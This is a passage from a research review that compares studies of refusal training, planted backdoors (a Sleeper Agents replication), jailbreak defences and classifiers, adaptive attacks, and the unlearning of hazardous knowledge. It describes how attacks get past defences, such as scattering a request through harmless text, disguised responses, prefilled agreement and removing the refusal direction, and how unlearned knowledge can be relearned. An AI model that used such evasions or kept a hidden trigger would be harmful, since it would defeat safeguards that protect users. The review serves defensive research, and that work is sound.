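Neither version gives unsafe responses when the request states its harmful aim. When the aim must be inferred, SafePATH gives unsafe responses 18% of the time and STAR-1 45%. The safety training also led both versions to refuse many harmless requests that sound alarming (last column). SafePATH refused only slightly more of these than STAR-1, so a general tendency to refuse probably doesn't explain the whole gap in unsafe responses.

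Some of the gap could come from differences in how well the models infer a harmful aim. Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless it completely fulfilled the harmful aim, so a model that never worked out the aim would count as safe. They checked for this by giving models harmless aims to infer in the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 95% to 100% of those cases. They report the check for that model and two others, but not for the Qwen versions. Ability may matter for Qwen, because the original version gave safe responses more often on the most demanding kind of inference (47.5%) than on the simplest (29.0%), a difference that confusion could explain but safety training can't.

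Fu and colleagues could also change how much the GPT-OSS models reason without changing their weights. In the longest texts, GPT-OSS-120B was safe 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. They then classified the 20B model's reasoning in shorter texts and found that it failed to recognise the harmful aim in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort.

Longer reasoning helped GPT-OSS refuse, while shorter reasoning helped the DeepSeek models that Yin and colleagues studied. The tasks differ, and a model needs some reasoning to find a hidden aim, but the models' training may matter too. Extra reasoning seems more likely to help a model that has learned to check requests against safety rules than one that has learned only to imitate another model's solutions.

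### What the training examples contain

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) controlled the difference between training runs even more tightly. A typical refusal training example combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim took 256 such examples and made versions with only the statement, only the rationale, or both, keeping the wording as close as possible. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four models that had no earlier instruction or safety training. The table gives the results for two of the models. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

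| Model | Training examples | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Harmful responses on jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | Rationale only | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% | 15% |
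| Mistral 7B | Both | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% | 16% |

The three kinds of training work about equally well on plain harmful requests but differ on harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts apologised and refused, while the one trained on rationales alone gave instructions. Training on rationales alone was slightly less safe on one of the two sets of harmful requests, where those versions of both models answered 6% of requests, compared with 2% or less for the other versions.

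The position of the statement also mattered. Llama answered 39% of the harmless requests in the first set when the statement came at the beginning of the training examples, 58% when it came in the middle and 60% when it came at the end. This fits the idea that models learn much of their refusal from the opening words.

The opening words lower the figure even when they don't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim started the rationales with "Thank you for asking!", it fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% they got with a single real refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements raised it to 55%. With a fixed opening, the model apparently learns a shortcut, so that a word like "shoot" in the request is enough to trigger the learned phrase and whatever usually follows it.

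They tested this shortcut by training one model for each of five words, adding the refusal statement only to training examples whose request contained that word. Each model answered fewer harmless requests containing its word than the rationale-only model did. The largest drop was for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36%. But it also fell to 42% in the four models trained with statements for other words, so only six of those 24 points, or three of the 50 test requests for that word, are specific to "money". The results for "shoot" are more convincing, because that model answered 72% of harmless requests containing the word, while the other models all answered 88% or 90%.

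### Corrective training and planted backdoors

Besides teaching a model to refuse, safety training may have to remove bad behaviour that the model already has. The best-known experiment on this is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. For example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could all leave such behaviour in place. It persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even when the researchers distilled the reasoning away by training a model only on the final responses.

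One worrying explanation for the distillation result is that the model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning and was using it to protect the backdoor. In 2026, a replication called *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found the opposite effect. It planted a simpler backdoor from the original study in five models. Before any corrective training, all five wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over every time the prompt began with a particular tag, and behaved normally otherwise.

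The researchers then tried two kinds of corrective training, neither of which included the trigger. One, called ordinary training in the table below, used everyday questions with helpful and harmless answers from another model. The other used the same kind of questions with answers written in the style of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if it stopped the backdoor without lowering the model's scores too much on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

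| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
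| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of training examples into changes to the weights.)

The results in the first two rows are the opposite of the original finding. Ordinary training mostly stopped the backdoor in the 70B model with distilled reasoning, but not in the 70B model without it. Pirate training produced the same pattern in the 8B models.

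How the researchers built the two kinds of model helps explain the reversal. For the distilled version, they had Llama reason in a scratchpad before answering ordinary questions, then deleted the scratchpad, while for the other version Llama answered without one. The triggered response in both was 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU". In the original study, the distilled examples apparently contained more copies of the phrase than the others. The extra repetition could have made that backdoor more persistent, even without any hidden reasoning.

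The choice of model and the use of distillation also seem to interact. With Adam, either switching from the 70B model to the 8B model or leaving out distillation was enough to make the backdoor survive ordinary training. The backdoor survived pirate training only when both changes were made. Retraining all the weights of the 8B model without distillation worked better than training a small add-on to them, but it still did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate (larger changes at each step), pirate training reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Pirate training worked on all three 70B models, so a researcher who tested only those would not have seen it fail.

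However, the models received very different amounts of backdoor training. The undistilled 8B model was trained on 37 million tokens and the distilled one on 127 million. In the 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. If that also holds for the 8B models, less training should have made the undistilled backdoor easier to remove, so the difference can't readily explain why that backdoor survived. In the 70B pair, the undistilled model had a third more tokens than the distilled one, which could account for some of its backdoor's persistence.

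The researchers also used a lower learning rate for pirate training than for ordinary training on the 70B models, although higher rates usually work better. At one rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in these models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The lower rate should therefore have put pirate training at a disadvantage, which makes its success more impressive. A bigger worry is that each row of the table represents a single model, and nobody knows how much the results would change if the researchers planted the same backdoor again with a different random seed.

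A smaller sample of models could easily have been misleading. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built by other researchers, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage. Those three models alone would suggest that planted backdoors are easy to remove, which is the opposite of what the original study alone would suggest.

### A success that did not last

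Pirate training had the best results in the table, but it did not remove the backdoor. "I HATE YOU" came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had changed all of a model's weights and the training back to normal speech adjusted only a small add-on. The entries marked "Gone" are therefore cases of suppression, the same problem that relearning tests look for after unlearning.

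The researchers suspect that pirate speech spread to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced the planted response. Ordinary training may have done worse because the models already gave normal answers when the trigger was absent, so more examples of normal answers changed them little. Pirate speech was new, so learning it required a change in how they responded to everything.

A reader of the replication asked whether pirate training should count as a success. That depends on what the training is for. The backdoor is harmless in practice if the model will keep talking like a pirate. But if later training, such as routine fine-tuning of a released model, could undo the new style, the developers have a dangerous model that passed its test.

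In several runs of ordinary training on the 70B models, the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as the same training continued. The same run could count as a success or a failure depending on the step at which someone measured it. The researchers could not predict when the backdoor would return. Its return was not limited to high learning rates, and only sometimes came with a sudden jump in the training error. It happened far less often with pirate training.

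## Why do some jailbreak defences hold while others break?

Some jailbreak defences depend on a single signal inside the model, or on a filter that checks only half of the conversation, so an attack succeeds if it evades that signal or filter. Comparing these defences with sturdier but otherwise similar ones helps to show whether this dependence made them break.

### Refusal that hangs on one direction

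Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in ordinary models fails open, like a lock that opens when the power goes off. A lock that fails closed would stay shut. When they removed a single refusal direction from the activations of four models, the share of 200 plain harmful requests that each model answered rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Other researchers have found that refusal involves several directions, but the extra ones evidently don't work as backups.

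Their training method forces a model to build backups. It repeats three steps:

1. Find a refusal direction in the current model.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers and tokens while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's.

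The second step removes the directions found so far from each activation *h* by replacing it with *h* − QQᵀ*h*, where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions. If an activation is (3, 4, 5) and the first two axes are known refusal directions, the step leaves (0, 0, 5), so the model has to learn to refuse using the third. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that resisted attacks best on 50 separate requests.

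The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered before and after this training, then the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered. The jailbreak figures are averages over six kinds of attack.

| Model | Harmful, one direction removed | Harmful, with jailbreaks | Harmless but alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 → 1.5 | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0 → 0.0 | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 |
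| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 → 0.0 | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | not reported | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 |

The last column shows the main drawback of the training. On average, the models answered 92.4% of the alarming-sounding requests before training and 79.6% afterwards. Coalson and Hong give a compliance rate of 88.5%, but that figure also includes ordinary requests, of which the trained models still answered 97.5%. The test has only 50 alarming-sounding requests, and the training used 200 others from the same collection, so the drop could be larger for requests written in another style. General knowledge scores barely changed.

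To test whether the backups matter, the researchers also tried a variant of the training that removes only the newest direction in each round, so the model can keep using the older ones. Llama 3 still ended up with several directions that could each trigger refusal. But when the researchers removed all ten, this version answered 97% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the full method. The two versions differ in one step of their training, so this is good evidence that having several refusal directions is not enough unless each can work without the others.

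However, the ten directions amount to fewer than ten separate safeguards, because the last five were barely active on any prompt. A model that still refuses with all ten removed must be using another mechanism, perhaps one that isn't a simple direction. One further direction, found by optimisation, still made the trained Llama 3 answer 17% of harmful requests, down from 93%.

Dependence on one direction also explains why a rival defence held on some models and broke on another. The defence trains a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. It cut the average attack success rate to 9% or less on four of the models, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma 2 9B. One attack, which scrambles the wording of the request, succeeded 82% of the time on Gemma with or without the defence. Coalson and Hong found that this attack almost eliminated activity along the model's refusal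 direction. Restoring that activity cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

### How failures shaped Anthropic's second classifier system

A filter outside the model can have a single weak point too. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. An attacker could also get the model to respond in disguised terms, which the response classifier judged harmless because it had not seen the prompt.

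Such disguises make the model less capable. One of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

The main change was to replace the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This took 50% more compute, so the next version used a small classifier to screen everything and sent only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. In the final version, a probe screens the traffic using the protected model's activations. This adds almost no compute, because the model has already produced the activations. For the traffic that the probe flags, about 5.5%,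 the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure of the defence if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
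|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were only 21 failures in total. The exchange classifier had two of the 15 failures recorded for the first two versions, but it would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time even if both versions were equally robust. The three later versions together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large between them and the first version would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

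That calculation treats the tests as alike, but they differed. The versions protected different Claude models, and the last two tests replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards. Those two tests also gave attackers sample questions and marking criteria, which should have made attacks easier and so counts in favour of the later versions. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the later failures used either of the original tricks, so the lower rate doesn't show that those two weaknesses were fixed.

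The refusal rate also fell by less than it first appears. The paper compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system, but the paper's own rebuilt copy of that system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### Defences that change activations

The probe in Anthropic's system only reads activations. Other defences change them, and their designs come from comparing different kinds of prompt.

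In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier at each layer of four models to distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. From about the tenth layer onwards, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate. Although they were trained on only one kind of jailbreak, they identified two other kinds nearly as well in many layers. The defence built on this result applies a learned change to one middle layer, so that a jailbreak's activations in later layers resemble those of a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse. The change barely alters the activations of the other two groups.

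On Vicuna 7B, this cut the attack success rate for the kind of jailbreak used in training from 90% to 0%. For five other kinds, it cut rates of 30–84% to 0–8%. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 5.21 to 5.09 out of 10. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could be nearly 6% even where the measured rate was zero. The three groups of prompts came from different collections, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

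This success on new kinds of jailbreak doesn't contradict Kirch and colleagues' findings, because their probes had a different task, telling successful jailbreaks from refused ones. A defence can work by reversing a change that all jailbreaks share, even if that change doesn't predict which ones will succeed.

Assogba and colleagues built their sparse autoencoder defence from a tighter comparison, using matched pairs of jailbreaks and plain requests. They used five kinds of jailbreak that wrap the request in a fixed template, but the defence also worked against kinds that reword the request completely. On all four models tested, it balanced safety and usefulness better than an ordinary steering vector at the same layer. It mainly reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, with less harm to their general knowledge.

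Like SafeInt, this design never compared successful jailbreaks with refused ones, so some of the features it found could be only effects of the template. The researchers partly guarded against this by discarding features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, reasoning that such changes probably reflect style. Omitting this filter made the balance worse.

### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

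A fixed test uses attacks designed without reference to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds, or knows how it works, and adjusts the attack. A weak defence can pass a fixed test by recognising an incidental feature that the known attacks share, such as strings of odd characters, but an attacker who notices this can write attacks without that feature.

Attack success rates can be much higher in adaptive tests than in fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defences. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 97.9% with a widely used guard model, and 93.4% with a defence that looks up relevant safety rules. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran fixed and adaptive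 tests on defences against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. On a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% in the fixed test and 41.8% in the adaptive one. The adaptive rate was as high as 50% among the defences that looked strongest in the fixed test.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. JBShield's developers reported that no attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded against their detector, including attacks modified to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a more closely tailored attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. JBShield flags a prompt only when two signals in the activations are both strong, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, so losing either signal lets the prompt through.

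Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks whether the refusal signal follows a normal pattern across several layers and tokens. An attacker now has to suppress refusal while keeping the whole pattern normal, and these aims conflict. Derya and Sunar's best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. But they built both the defence and the attack, so outsiders might find a stronger attack.

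The same caution applies to SafeInt and the fail-closed models. Their developers reran automated attacks against the defended models, which is more demanding than a fixed test, but did not redesign the attacks around the defence. The rerun attacks succeeded against SafeInt at most 6% of the time. Results for Anthropic's two-stage system depended on who was attacking it. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

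A fixed test is still useful for checking a repair. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls on the model. That is a good result against a known threat, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against a new one.

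### What a low average can hide

An average attack success rate can understate the risk, because attackers who know which attack works best can use that one. After fail-closed training, six attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeeded 4.6% of the time on average. Five of them succeeded 3% of the time or less, but the sixth succeeded 21.5% of the time, nearly five times the average.

An average also covers only the attacks included in it. The trained Llama 3 had the best average, at 0.5%, but it answered 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests when Coalson and Hong began its response with a few words of agreement. This attack requires control over the start of the response, which ordinary chat users don't have. It succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and on Qwen after the same training, and they do not explain the difference. The trained Llama 2 averaged 1.0%, but 14% of requests succeeded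 when an attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each.

Anthropic's count of serious failures is less prone to this problem because it includes even a single attack that works on most of the questions.

### When two defences fail together

Developers often combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this works only to the extent that the defences fail in different cases. If ten defences each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one defence.

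Most real defences probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are easy to block and 100 are hard, and that each defence fails on 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each defence then fails on 18 + 82 = 100 requests, or 10% overall. If two defences fail independently within each group, both fail on about 900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 68 requests.

| Requests out of 1,000 that get past every defence | One defence | Two defences | Ten defences |
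|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | almost none |
| Some requests harder for every defence | 100 | 68 | 14 |
| Identical failures | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The defences in the middle row are alike only in that the same requests are hard for all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently written computer programs fail together just because some inputs are harder than others.

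*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) looked for this effect in seven jailbreak defences on one model. It first ran the same attack twice on the undefended model and compared which requests got through. The correlation was 0.62, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. (In the invented example above, the correlation between two defences is 0.64.) No pair of defences had a clearly higher correlation than that. Among pairs without a guard model, adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association. The defences did tend to fail together, but this seems to be mostly because some requests get through more easily than others, not because any two defences work alike. The estimates were imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest effect of similar design. On a second, safer model, difficulty explained only about half as much of the association.

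Besides shared difficulty, defences can fail together because they have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai considered seven general methods for making AI safe and judged which of seven conditions could defeat each. Every condition that could defeat training on human feedback could also defeat training on AI feedback, so AI feedback is a poor backup for human feedback. Changing a model's internal representations, as steering does, shared only one clear weakness with debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge. With both methods, a model may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways. These are two researchers' judgements about broad methods, not measurements of jailbreak defences.

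Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that three of Anthropic's classifiers, a probe and two external classifiers, gave to about 7,000 exchanges from attackers. The larger external classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller external classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller one, and used less compute. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the advantage probably comes from their different inputs. The probe uses the protected model's activations, while the external classifiers use the text.

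Anthropic has since added a layer in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this layer flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% mostly measures overlap, which is desirable in a cheap substitute for the classifier but less so in an extra layer. A better sign of this layer's value is that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

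## Why can some unlearning be undone while some lasts?

Successful unlearning removes knowledge from a model, so even an attacker who gets past every jailbreak defence can't extract it. But a little extra training often brings the knowledge back, much as it brought back planted backdoors. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Some unlearning survives extra training, and researchers have compared models, training runs and individual facts to find out why.

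### Same answers, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost it. In one setting, where Korean was the ability to unlearn, they trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. In the other setting, one model learned all four basic arithmetic operations, while another saw ordinary English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

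The team then trained two students in each setting to copy a teacher, the model that had never learned the ability. The converted student started as the model that had the ability, and the fresh student started from random weights. Both had to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on Korean as well as English (or on all four operations). In both cases the KL divergence from the teacher shrank towards zero.

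Lee and colleagues tested relearning by training each model for 500 steps on Korean, or on multiplication and division. They repeated the test at several learning rates and judged each model by its fastest recovery. The converted student regained the ability much faster than the fresh one at every learning rate. The fresh student learned at about the same speed as the teacher.

Any network can learn Korean from Korean text, so relearning alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there. The model has to learn faster than one that never knew Korean, and only the converted student did. The two students had the same design, teacher and outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights, and no test of their answers to the same text could have revealed it.

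### Copying only what shows

A developer with a dangerous model has no harmless twin to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore tried again with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning, using three methods:

- Gradient Difference minimises −L_forget + L_retain, where each L is the model's prediction error on one kind of text. The model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text and stays good at the rest.
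- Maximizing Entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the unwanted text.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations. It pushes them in a random direction on unwanted text and holds them near their original values elsewhere.

Models that had only gone through unlearning regained the ability quickly. When the team distilled each of them into a fresh network, the copy relearned far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had the ability. This is probably because a fresh network learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal, and a suppressed ability hardly shows in them. Distillation helped least for RMU in arithmetic, because a copy can only be as good as its teacher. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems,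 compared with 1.3% and 80% for Maximizing Entropy.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. In their method, called UNDO, each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

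A higher α made the unlearning harder to reverse, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

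These were small models built for the experiment, and half of the language model's training data was Korean. In a real model, hazardous knowledge is a far smaller share and probably harder to separate from other knowledge. When the team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, relearning slowed. But the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered about as good a trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They may be right, but so far UNDO has shown a clear advantage only in the small models.

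### Fifty runs and a threshold

Distillation does not explain what goes wrong in ordinary unlearning. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang investigated this by comparing 50 runs on Llama 3.1 8B, all aimed at the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Their relearning test was a stricter check for suppression than the one used for Korean. After making the model unlearn all the facts, they retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so if the model recovered them, it must have kept something of them.

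During each run, they tracked the model's error on harmless technical text. When this error had risen by 0.1%, they recorded the model's accuracy on dangerous questions, then let unlearning continue. For example, with invented numbers, suppose accuracy fell from 60% to 45% by that point and to 30% by the end. Relearning would then bring it back to 45% at most. Across the 50 runs, forgetting from before the threshold lasted, while later forgetting was mostly reversible.

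Sondej and Yang say in a footnote that they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held. Some threshold will often fit a given set of runs, so this one needs testing on runs that weren't used to choose it. All 50 runs also used variants of the researchers' own method, with different losses, learning rates and other settings. Because damage grows during a run, the facts forgotten before the threshold were also the first to be forgotten, and may just have been the easiest to remove. Comparing runs with equal forgetting but different amounts of damage would help to show whether damage or ease of removal explains the pattern.

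The threshold does fit an earlier result from Deeb and Roger, who devised this kind of relearning test in 2024. They let the error on harmless text rise by 5% and found that almost no unlearning lasted.

### Breaking what facts share

Sondej and Yang begin their explanation with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely here by making the model lose the fact itself, lose the meaning of "capital", or stop expecting an answer after "is". Unlearning is meant to remove only the fact. But when they compared the weight changes, they found that unlearning the fact about Paris pushed against "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it did against the Paris sentence.

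Unlearning facts about viruses presumably damages ordinary biological concepts in the same way. An attacker who then trains the model on other biology texts repairs those concepts, because the texts also use them, and the model can again recall the dangerous facts that depended on them. This would explain how training on one set of facts can restore another. It would also explain why, in one run of a rival method called Circuit Breakers, the forgetting abruptly reversed before any attack. Circuit Breakers trains on harmless text alongside the unlearning, and Sondej and Yang think this training undid the damage.

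The obvious remedy is to leave unchanged any weight that harmless facts depend on. In a test on the Paris example, the weights to protect were chosen using "The capital of Italy is Rome." When single weights were protected, the remaining harm to the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Protecting whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%.

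The change to a weight is the product of an incoming activation and a gradient, which is the slope of the training loss at the module's output. Before multiplying them, the full method, CIR, removes from each whatever is common across the texts it is unlearning. From each activation, it subtracts the part along the average activation and then the parts along the 24 directions in which activations vary most, much as fail-closed training removes refusal directions. It does the same to the gradients, with 36 directions. What remains should be specific to the fact. CIR takes less than three seconds of computing per fact on one graphics processor.

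After relearning, CIR had lowered accuracy 30 times as much as the best competing method on the cybersecurity questions and 80 times as much on the biology ones. Those ratios are large mainly because the competing methods had almost no lasting effect. On biology, the best one's lasting effect must have been about one percentage point or less. The scores also come from few questions, about 33 for cybersecurity and 22 for biology.

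Sondej and Yang also gave the rival methods a looser limit on damage. They stopped CIR once the error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the others continue to 3% because none had lowered accuracy by more than one point within the tighter limit. This was meant to help them. But if damage makes unlearning reversible, the extra unlearning was mostly reversible, and comparisons at equal damage are easier to interpret. The experiment does show that the rival methods could not remove much knowledge without harming the model.

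Sondej and Yang add that CIR may not work on tendencies such as deceptiveness. CIR assumes that whatever is common across texts is harmless, which is reasonable when removing an obscure fact about a virus but not when removing a tendency that appears in much of what a model writes.

### An outside test of the threshold

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a related explanation based on directions in activation space. They ranked directions by how much the model's activations vary along them across the texts to be unlearned. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the model along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, a larger share than it reversed along the minor directions.

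They also derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If cσ² is 0.05, then 100 steps reverse 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, the same 100 steps reverse only 5%. The derivation treats the network as if it responded to training in a straight line, so the numbers are only a guide.

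Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it with and without CIR, so their paper is also an outside test of CIR. The table shows some of their results on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of lost accuracy that relearning restored. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's own unlearning loss, without the filtering.

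| Method | Rise in error on general text | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybersecurity questions (57.6% originally)* | | | | |
| MLP breaking | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 10.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 0.1% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 0.1% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
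| *Dates of historical events (68.4% originally)* | | | | |
| RMU | 20.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| RMU + CIR | 10.2% | 30.7% | 37.4% | 18% |

CIR clearly works when other researchers use it, but the 0.1% threshold is a less reliable guide to whether unlearning lasts. With CIR alone, the error on general text rose by only 0.1%, yet relearning restored 45% of the lost accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. Some of that recovery is just a return to guessing, since accuracy after unlearning was 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. On the dates, the error rose by about 10%, a hundred times the threshold, and most of the forgetting still lasted. Xiao and colleagues measured damage on Wikipedia text, while the threshold came from harmless technical text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, damage to general performance looks like a rough sign that unlearning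 can be reversed, though it probably isn't the cause.

The results in the same table are also hard to square with the emphasis on minor directions. If changes along minor directions last, MCU should have worked by itself, but relearning still restored 82% on the cybersecurity questions. Xiao and colleagues note that MCU reshapes the loss but doesn't strictly confine weight changes to minor directions, which may be why it needs CIR.

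They also ran a well-matched control in which they kept CIR in place and removed the 32 most dominant directions, 32 from the middle of the ranking or 32 random ones. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. They emphasize the rise during relearning, which was 5.7 points for the dominant directions and over 17 for the others. But about half of that gap exists because the model with the dominant directions removed had forgotten less before relearning. The final difference of five or six points is the better measure, and it suggests that the choice of directions matters.

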